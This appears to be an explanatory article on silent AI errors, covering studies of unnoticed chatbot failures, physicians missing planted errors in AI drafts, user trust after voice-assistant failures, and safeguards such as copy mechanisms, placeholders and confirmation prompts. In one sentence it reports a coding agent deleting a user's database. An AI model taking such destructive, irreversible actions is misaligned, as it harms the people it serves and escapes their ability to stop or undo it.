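In the largest count of unnoticed failures, Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. A language model judged that 62,557 of them had failed in some way. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the assistant or repeating the request. In the remaining 9%, the user reacted to one problem but let another pass. The failures include all kinds of wrong answers and misread requests, so the 79% figure is not specific to lost details.

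The labels are also indirect. Three models first tagged each chat with signals such as user frustration or a factual error. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short report of those tags, without the chat itself, to decide whether the conversation had failed. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when they worked from these reports, compared with 86% when they worked from the chats alone. Potts and Sudhof chose the method with the higher agreement, but two judges who read the same short report have less to disagree about. Neither figure measures agreement with people.

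A bigger difficulty is that 63% of the conversations consist of one request and one reply. A user who spots a bad answer and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believes it. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The two percentages are consistent if nearly every failed single-turn chat counted as invisible and such chats made up almost 60% of all failures.

Even in longer chats, users who don't complain may still have noticed the problem. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the conversation stops before the user gets what they wanted. Some of those users probably knew the answer was bad, but the label doesn't distinguish them from users who believed it.

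Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-turn requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. The drop in failures is informative, although Opus judged its own replies along with the others. The high share of invisible failures was almost inevitable, because no users saw the new replies, so none could react to them.

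People seem more likely to react to a failure when they can easily check the output. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where a user can run the code and see it fail. The user gets no such signal when a message is missing its date.

### Doctors who check AI drafts

Researchers who plant errors in a text can tell whether a reader who reports no problems has missed any. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary care physicians, in a study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. On average, the physicians failed to correct 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that some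 of the errors had serious implications for safety.

The four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, so one unusually subtle error can't explain this result. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, and they missed the error in about 53 of the 80 reviews. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each draft, which accounts for 52 of those misses.

In a survey, 90% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. If all 20 answered, at least 17 of them both sent a faulty reply and called the drafts trustworthy. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but they had missed most of the errors in the other four.

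This was a small simulation in one hospital system, and doctors may take more care with patients they know. No group checked replies written by colleagues, so the result doesn't show that people check AI text less carefully than human text. The replies were also not near copies of a source text. Finding an error in them may require medical knowledge, whereas anyone with both texts can find a date missing from a near copy. Lost details could therefore be easier to catch, provided the reader compares the texts.

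Nobody knows how often clinicians make that comparison. *From authoring to editing* (2026) points out that human review protects patients only if the review happens and the reviewer is good at it. Published studies of AI scribes mostly measure time and workload, so they can't show whether either condition is met.

Checking also takes time, which these products are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. If so, a doctor can save time only by editing less than the drafts need.

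### Which failures hurt trust in a voice assistant?

Other research covers how people respond once they know about an error, and much of it concerns voice assistants from before large language models. For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures from 107 users of products such as Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, and sorted them into 12 sources of failure. They then showed 268 people one example from each source and asked them to imagine that an assistant they had used before had made that mistake. Participants rated, from 0 to 100%, their confidence that the assistant was capable (ability), that its design served its users (benevolence) and that it would not cause harm (integrity).

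The table gives average confidence after five of the 12 sources of failure.

| Source | Example from a user | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Asked the age of a fighter called Johnny Walker, gives the founding date of the whisky company | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Truncation | Asked to multiply four numbers, multiplies the first three | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Incorrect action | Gives the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44.0 | 54.3 |
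| Transcription | Asked about Murrieta, California, gives the temperature in Marietta, Georgia | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Overcapture | Keeps listening until the user gives up and turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Confidence in the assistant's ability was lowest after overcapture and after missed triggers, in which the assistant doesn't respond at all. Truncation and transcription, the nearest equivalents to an omission and a substitution, did less damage. Baughan and colleagues suggest that people resent failures that waste their time, and are more forgiving when they can see why the assistant went wrong.

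Integrity, or how sure people were that the assistant would do them no harm, followed a different pattern. It was lowest, at 53.6, after incorrect actions, where the assistant seems to have understood the request but gives false information. Of the error types, this one most resembles a silent error. The user who reported being given the wrong closing time discovered the error only after driving to the restaurant.

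Every participant in the survey learned of the failure from the description, so the ratings can't show how an error affects trust while it goes unnoticed. The survey also had no version of the scenario in which the assistant worked properly, so the ratings show which failures people judge more harshly, but not how far trust falls after any of them.

Some of the examples also contain the clue that exposed the error. "54 times 39 times 33 is 69,498" shows that the fourth number, 22, is missing, and the weather report names the wrong state. But the booking assistant's "Your two rooms in Leeds are cancelled" contains no date that could make a user suspicious. Other replies from that generation of assistants were just as uninformative. In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023) ended their requests with deliberately unintelligible phrases.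 When they told Siri about a dentist's appointment and garbled the rest, it replied that it had found no such appointment in the next three months, which a user could easily take for an answer to the whole request.

### Leaving a task and coming back

Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 users about failures they remembered. One had asked an assistant to call someone, and it brought up a different name. This person chose the contact manually for the next few calls, then tried the assistant again while walking to the car with keys in one hand. Another, whose text messages kept losing words, barely used the assistant for messages any more. A third stopped using it to look for a particular sweater but still used it to search for groceries.

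Users usually gave up the task that had failed, kept using the assistant for easy things such as music, and returned to the harder task after a while. Trust also depended on the stakes. After reading about a failure, survey participants rated their trust in the assistant to play a song at 3.29 out of 5, to text a coworker at 2.34 and to transfer money at 1.56. However, the interviews depend on memory, and all the participants used voice assistants regularly, so the findings leave out people who had given up on them altogether.

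For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon smart speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks, with a device that recorded each exchange and the ten seconds after it. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 (24.8%) contained an error. Judging by what the participants said or did next, they recognised 79.8% of the errors that disrupted the conversation. The next attempt resolved only about a quarter of all errors. If a chain of failed attempts counts as one error, 46% eventually ended in success. Neither the error rate nor the success of retries clearly improved over the four weeks.

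The 80% recognition rate is far higher than the physicians', but most of these errors were hard to miss. In about half, the speaker did nothing or gave a stock reply such as "Sorry, I don't know that." The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often users notice when the assistant does the wrong thing but sounds as if it has done the right one.

Halfway through the study, Mahmood and colleagues added a version that used ChatGPT. Only four households tried it, in 64 exchanges. About 31% of these exchanges failed, compared with 43% of ordinary questions to Alexa, and most of these failures came from the Alexa software around ChatGPT. Today's assistants presumably make fewer of the obvious errors that people in this study often recognised.

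AI agents do more than chatbots between one message from the user and the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 publicly reported incidents and argue that how much an agent does between messages largely determines what a person can see, stop or undo. Someone whose chatbot behaves strangely can close the window, but when Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's database in July 2025, the founder found out after it had finished. These incidents update the older research on failures but not the research on trust, because errors that nobody discovers never enter an incident database, and the databases record interactions between the person and the agent less consistently than most other details.

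### Do silent errors leave trust too high?

People who don't see errors have no reason to lower their trust, so they may rely on the assistant more than its accuracy warrants. When an error eventually comes to light, perhaps at a hotel desk, they may trust the assistant less in general and stop using it even for things it does well, such as correcting spelling.

In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians missed most of the errors in the drafts and called the drafts trustworthy. But the study doesn't show that missing the errors kept their trust high, because it didn't compare them with physicians who had learned what they missed.

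There is better evidence that discovering an error changes behaviour. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whom Baughan and colleagues cite, reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. But seeing errors doesn't always lead to avoidance. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* (2026), junior doctors saw errors in AI-written documents during a simulation. They still found the system impressive but concluded, reasonably, that someone had to check its work.

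The last part, in which distrust spreads to tasks the assistant does well, has the least support. Most of the people Baughan and colleagues interviewed distrusted the assistant only for tasks similar to the one it had failed. One became wary of requesting certain musicians but still thought the assistant was a very good music player. An exception was a user who could not get it to play songs in other languages and decided that it could not understand anything they said in another language.

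Those failures were mostly obvious when they happened, and a silent one might damage trust more widely. A user who discovers that one relayed message lost its date has reason to wonder whether the previous fifty, which also looked fine, had errors too, whereas a refused request gives no reason to doubt the assistant's earlier work. This is a reasonable guess, but none of these studies tests it by following the same people from an unnoticed error, through its discovery, to what they delegate afterwards.

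None of these studies isolates errors in near-copied text, either. Potts and Sudhof counted failures of all kinds, and the physicians were checking new replies. The truncation and transcription examples come closest, but they mix lost words with other mishearings, and the participants knew about every error in advance.

### Why complaints and satisfaction scores are poor monitors

A complaint requires an error, a user who notices it and a user who bothers to report it:

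expected complaints = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

A fall in complaints can therefore mean fewer errors or less noticeable ones. Suppose a relay service mishandles 200 messages a month, 150 with obvious faults, such as a garbled sentence, and 50 with silent ones. Users report 40% of the obvious faults and 4% of the silent ones, which makes 62 complaints. An update then reverses the proportions, to 50 obvious faults and 150 silent ones. Complaints fall to 26, although the service still mishandles 200 messages and its users now act on more of them. The numbers are invented, but the shift toward silent faults is realistic. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, stronger models lost less content, but their losses were harder to notice.

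Potts and Sudhof warn that a monitor based on overt reactions would catch just 12% of failures. But the 9% of failures they class as mixed also contain an overt reaction, so the monitor could flag 21% of the failed conversations. In the mixed cases, it would still miss the problem the user didn't notice. In their example, a user corrects a factual error without noticing that the assistant has dropped one of the requirements.

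The number of errors software can detect from users' reactions depends heavily on which reactions it counts. In the home study, people reacted aloud to only 13.8% of errors, and those reactions included thanking the speaker after six errors and making a positive comment after five. Counting retries as well would have revealed far more errors, but users retry only after noticing that something is wrong.

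Satisfaction scores can also be collected too early to reflect errors. The traveller would probably give the booking assistant full marks on the day it replied and discover the mistake weeks later. Until then, a rating can reflect only what the user can see, such as speed, tone and fluent writing. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 95% of physicians found the drafts helpful. People may even approve of changes they dislike. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers endorsed altered versions of their opinions despite objecting to the distortions.

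Ratings may also cover too few outputs to reveal a rare error. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a two-month pilot of an AI scribe, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). If one note in 100 had lost an allergy, about 75 notes would have been faulty, but the physicians would have evaluated only three or four of them and might not have noticed the missing allergy in each.

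The same pilot also looked at how much of the text physicians edited, which doesn't depend on anyone filling in a form. But a physician may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because they didn't read it closely, and good prose makes the two harder to tell apart. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts, mainly because the abstracts read well, and that they felt more confident about the changes they did make.

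Complaints are still worth reading because a sudden rise can quickly reveal a new fault, and a single report may expose an error that affects thousands of other messages. But a low number of complaints doesn't show that the outputs preserve details. Checking that requires comparing a random sample of outputs, including ones that users liked, with their sources.

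## What keeps critical details intact?

Checks and samples find lost details after a model has dropped them. Developers can also make such losses less likely, mainly by giving the model fewer chances to change words that should stay the same.

### Copying words instead of generating them again

Even when writing a near copy, a language model normally chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, so it risks an error at every name and date. In a 2020 study of relayed messages, Einolghozati and colleagues tested a model that could copy words from the request instead.

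The task was to turn a request such as "ask my wife if she can pick up the kids" into the message "can you pick up the kids". Annotators collected about 3,000 requests and reworded the messages as little as possible. More than half needed no rewording. A program that sent every message exactly as the user had phrased it scored 80.6 on BLEU and matched the annotators' preferred version 55% of the time, even though it was wrong on every message that needed a change.

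A copy mechanism gives the model two sets of probabilities for each new word, one covering its whole vocabulary and the other covering only the words in the source. The model then mixes them:

P(word) = (1 − α) × P_vocab(word) + α × P_copy(word)

The model sets α, the weight on copying, separately for each word. Suppose the next word should be "Priya", but the vocabulary distribution gives "Maria" a probability of 0.4 and "Priya" 0.3. If copying gives "Priya" 0.9 and "Maria" 0, and α is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.78 for "Priya" and 0.08 for "Maria".

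With a mechanism for copying words from the source, a small network trained from scratch reproduced 96.6% of the messages that needed no change, up from 62.3% without it. BART, a larger model already trained on a lot of text, had less to gain. It sometimes replaced people's names, but at first it didn't use an added copy mechanism because its own way of generating words already worked well, so the researchers penalised it during training whenever it gave too little probability to copying a word that was in the source. The share of its outputs that matched the preferred version rose from 88.2% to 89.3%.

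The mix of error types changed more than the total number of errors. The table covers outputs that matched none of the annotators' versions, though some of these outputs were still acceptable.

| | BART | BART with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Of these: copying errors, mostly in names | 24% | 8% |
| Of these: content invented or left out | 4% | 14% |
| Of these: grammatical errors | 13% | 10% |
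| Of these: acceptable | 59% | 68% |

The test set had about 600 messages. If the percentages cover all the mismatches, copying errors fell from about 14 messages to 4, while invented or missing content rose from about 2 to 7. The two kinds together fell by about a third, so copying helped overall. Five extra messages are too few to show that copying causes omissions, but it doesn't prevent them either, because a model can copy every word it uses and still skip "and then cancel".

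Models newer than BART still have trouble copying text exactly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small open-weight models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, as well as random strings resembling security keys. On average, the models reproduced 51.9% exactly. One wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key, and one stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure.

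Their remedy, CopyGen, leaves the model unchanged. It finds where the end of the output matches the source, proposes the words that follow there, and accepts them one at a time for as long as the model's adjusted score for the source stays high enough. This raised exact matches to 70.3% and made generation about 15 times faster. Training the models on the task raised exact matches to 91.3%, and combining that training with CopyGen raised them to 95.2%. A simpler rule that always copied the longest matching passage reached only 26.3% because it had no way to determine where to stop copying. CopyGen needs the model's internal scores, so developers can't use it if they can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies.

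For longer documents, a model can specify which lines to keep, and ordinary code can copy them. In *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026), the model writes a short program such as "copy lines 1 to 40, insert this sentence, copy lines 42 to 90". Correct programs rebuilt all 482 test documents exactly, but the method depends on choosing the right lines. When Liu randomly shifted the ends of the ranges by at most one line, only 15.5% of the documents came out right. A range that ends one line early deletes a line, and the text may still read well without it.

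Many coding assistants use search-and-replace instead, in which the model quotes the passage to change and supplies a new one. Even with the right edits, this failed on 6% to 19% of documents in Liu's three collections, because the quoted text could occur in more than one place. Software can detect this and refuse the edit. A model with access to such methods may still use them badly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, basic file tools did not reduce the losses.

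### Tagging each word to keep, delete or change

A tagging model labels each word in the source as keep, delete, or replace, and code then applies the labels. To lose the date from the hotel request, a tagger would have to mark "14" and "March" for deletion, whereas a model that generates text can lose the date by not reproducing it.

Taggers are better at leaving text unchanged than at rewording it. Einolghozati and colleagues tested one called LaserTagger, which was right on 97.2% of messages that needed no rewording, the best result of any system they trained. On messages that needed rewording, it was right on 75.8%, compared with 80.0% for BART with copying, and it produced sentences like "did you I leave my sunglasses there". A quarter of its mismatches had missing or invented content, so deleting the wrong word is also a risk.

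The advantage is clearer on unfamiliar text. *Robust Dialogue Utterance Rewriting as Sequence Tagging* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2020) rewrites the last line of Chinese conversations so that it makes sense alone. Its tagger can keep or delete each word and insert a phrase from earlier in the conversation. In one case, a user wanted a ride from Xi'an to Shangluo and later asked only "can you find any". Two competing systems dropped Xi'an and rewrote this as a request for a ride involving Shangluo. The tagger kept both cities because it only had to mark where the earlier phrase began and ended.

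Both kinds of system did poorly on conversations from a different collection. Exact matches fell from 51.3% to 7.4% for a model that generated its text, and from 63.0% to 31.8% for the best tagger. The tagger also can't produce rewrites that need words found nowhere in the conversation. About 6% of the examples needed such words, and the researchers removed them from the data.

Replacing words brings back some risk of changing the meaning. *Thutmose Tagger* (Antonova, Bakhturina and Ginsburg, 2022) uses tags to turn spoken numbers into digits, so that "twenty thirteen" becomes "2013". It assigns each spoken word a fragment of the written form, chosen from about 2,100 fragments for English. On 17,242 Russian examples, the tagger made 37 errors that changed the meaning, compared with 45 for a system that generated the digits freely. It did better on plain numbers (7 errors against 18) but slightly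 worse on amounts of money (10 against 7).

The free generator turned "Air Canada seven seven three" into "Air Canada 777", presumably because 777 is a common aircraft. The tagger got the flight number right, but it wrote "twelve thousand seventy one" as 120071. Its training data split such numbers in two ways, with the zero assigned to either "thousand" or "seventy". The tagger combined the two and wrote both zeros. But a developer can see which fragment the tagger assigned to each word and correct the training data.

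### Hiding the values from the model

Another way to protect a value is to keep it out of the model's reach. Software swaps each value for a placeholder, the model rewrites the text around it, and the software puts the value back. The hotel request would become:

> Please confirm and then cancel the NUMBER_1 rooms booked in PLACE_1 for DATE_1.

The model can't change 14 March to 15 March because DATE_1 replaces the date in its input. It can still leave out DATE_1, but code can detect that by searching for one exact string, which is easier than checking for a date that could be written a dozen ways. The placeholders don't protect the verb, so a version without "and then cancel" would still contain all three.

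Developers now use placeholders with language models mainly for privacy. *Redacting Personal Data* describes a typical arrangement where neither the company running the model nor the service's own logs receive the real names. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested whether software could correctly restore the original values. Two small models wrote summaries and reply letters based on artificial contracts, medical summaries and similar documents. The software restored all but one placeholder across 760 English answers. In Russian, it restored only 94.6% of name placeholders, mostly because Russian surnames change their endings with the grammar and the software chose wrong forms, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov".

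The English result is impressive but gives little information about omissions, because Beskorovainyi counted only the placeholders that appeared in an answer. That method is reasonable for summaries but useless for a relay service, which must keep every placeholder. With a different tool's tags and instructions, one of the models dropped all the tags from more than half its answers. The test also didn't check whether each value returned to the right place, so an answer that swapped the dates in "Move the booking from DATE_1 to DATE_2" would have passed.

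Models can also invent placeholders. One of Beskorovainyi's two models did so 21 times in its English answers, and the software had nothing to replace them with. *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves such placeholders unresolved instead of guessing. This is better because a reader who sees "ORG_2" in a letter knows that something went wrong.

Realistic stand-ins, such as a false name in place of the real one, read more naturally but make it riskier to restore the original text. *SurrogateShield* (2026) uses the example of "Ashley Wise" as a stand-in. If the software also searched for "Ashley" alone, it could replace the "Ashley" in "Ashley County" with the real person's first name. The system therefore searches for parts of a name only when it hasn't found the full name.

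### Grammars that rule out impossible readings

Sproat and Jaitly kept their network from choosing the wrong unit by using a number grammar, a set of rules listing every acceptable way to read an expression aloud. The grammar also rewarded the network for finishing the phrase. Without that reward, the network could have read "200 kg" as just "two hundred".

On sentences chosen for their amounts and units, the grammar raised accuracy from 97.9% to 99.1% for measurements and from 96.5% to 97.1% for money. Almost all the remaining measurement errors came from inputs the grammar didn't recognise, such as 30' for thirty feet, which the network processed without the grammar's help.

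Grammars can't settle what an ambiguous expression such as "1/4" means. *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (2022) therefore uses a grammar to list all the valid readings and a language model to pick the one that fits the sentence. The model may pick the wrong reading, but it can't pick "one fifth" because the grammar doesn't list it. For the reverse task, *Dynamic Context-Aware Streaming Pretrained Language Model For Inverse Text Normalization* (2025) uses a language model to mark where the numbers are in a speech transcript and a grammar to convert them to digits.

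Grammars remain attractive because they are fast and predictable. *THA* (2026), a grammar for Khmer, converts a typical sentence from written to spoken form in 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop. The traditional drawback is the labour of writing the rules, which takes knowledge of both the language and the software. This work is probably getting easier, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote accurate number-naming programs in the test by Li and Sproat. A developer could have a model write the rules once, test them thoroughly, and then run them without the model.

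### Reading the values back

All of these methods can fail, and often only the sender knows what the message should contain, so an assistant can ask the sender to confirm the details before it acts. Explicit confirmation asks about the values directly: "Cancel two rooms in Leeds on 14 March. Is that right?" Implicit confirmation includes them in the next question, as in "Which card should receive the refund for 14 March?" This saves a turn, but the sender has to spot a wrong date while thinking about something else.

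*Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* describes an early trial of two versions of a telephone travel service. One version repeated the departure and arrival cities while asking what time the caller wanted to leave. Callers and the system needed more turns to correct speech recognition errors with this version. The increase was smaller with cooperative callers, but a public service can't count on its callers being cooperative.

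Explicit questions can also fail. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* reports an experiment in which 16 students planned train routes by voice or keyboard. In four of the seven unsuccessful attempts, the student rejected a poor route the system had proposed, but the speech recogniser turned the rejection into an acceptance. In the other three, the student misunderstood what the system had done and stopped, believing the task was complete. Answering with an on-screen button would prevent the recognition errors but not the misunderstandings.

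Correcting a value can be harder than noticing that it's wrong, as Ray and Barres found with voice agents. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that asks the user about words the recogniser transcribed with low confidence. In one example, this cut the word error rate of a garbled financial statement from 41.0% to 2.4%. In another, the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still produced "Zoe". Both examples were selected, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

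The source of the readback matters as much as its wording. Ordinary code should write the question from the record that the software is about to use. A language model that can see the whole conversation may say "14 March" even if the booking record has no date, and the user will then approve a search that covers every stay in Leeds. Code would turn the empty date field into "Cancel two rooms in Leeds, any date?", which few travellers would accept.

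### Marking what changed

For written text, the equivalent of a readback is to mark the differences from the source:

> Please confirm ~~and then cancel~~ the two rooms booked in Leeds for 14 March.

The marks turn a silent loss into a visible one, although they work best for grammar correction and other light edits.

People can miss inaccurate edits even when an editor shows them every change. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested InkSync, an editor that shows writers each change a language model suggests. Some participants also had a feature that warned them about new information and helped them verify it, and some documents went through a separate audit afterwards. With both safeguards, people prevented or caught 73% of the inaccurate edits, more than three times the rate with neither. This means that at least three quarters of the inaccurate edits got through when people had neither safeguard.

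Those errors were mostly wrong facts, which a writer may not recognise on sight. A deleted "not" in the writer's own sentence should be easier to judge. But someone who has just accepted fifty harmless comma changes may well accept the next change without looking at it, so an editor would do better to show changes to numbers, names, negations and verbs separately from punctuation changes.

### Matching the safeguards to the cost of an error

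Each safeguard costs something, whether in development, computing or the user's patience. For confirmation, a rough rule is to ask when:

chance of an error × share of errors the user would catch × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant gets one cancellation in 100 wrong, each mistake costs £300, and travellers catch half of the mistakes when asked to confirm. Asking them to confirm then saves an average of £1.50 per request, which is worth the few seconds it takes. If the assistant is polishing a thank-you note, where a mistake might cost 50p, asking saves a quarter of a penny at the same rates. The share of mistakes caught will probably fall if the assistant asks about everything, because people will stop reading the questions.

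Here is how a developer might treat three jobs:

| Job | Keeping the details | Checking | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing a note to the hotel | Small edits only | Compare numbers, names and negations | Marked changes |
| Relaying the Leeds request to a clerk | Send the original words if they need no change, otherwise protect the values | Match values and actions, then test entailment in both directions | The final message, before it goes |
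| Cancelling the rooms automatically | Store actions, their order and all values in a record | Stop if a field is empty or the search finds two bookings | An explicit question written from the record |

The relayed request needs the least technology. "Please confirm and then cancel the two rooms booked in Leeds for 14 March" already makes sense to a clerk, so the software can forward it without a model. If the request needs rewording, the software can attach the original underneath. The clerk can then check it if in doubt, though the message will be slightly longer and will show the clerk whatever else the traveller said.

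Automatic cancellation needs the most caution because it may be impossible to undo. Where the hotel allows it, the software could hold the cancellation for an hour and send the traveller a notice that includes the date. The software should store any standing instruction, such as "never cancel without asking me", separately so that it can't be lost in a summary.

Safeguards that share a component protect less than they seem to. If the same program finds the values for the placeholders and for the later check, a date it misses, such as "the Saturday after Mum's birthday", is neither protected nor checked. An entailment test or a question-based check works differently, so it might catch the loss. Either way, the verb needs a separate check.
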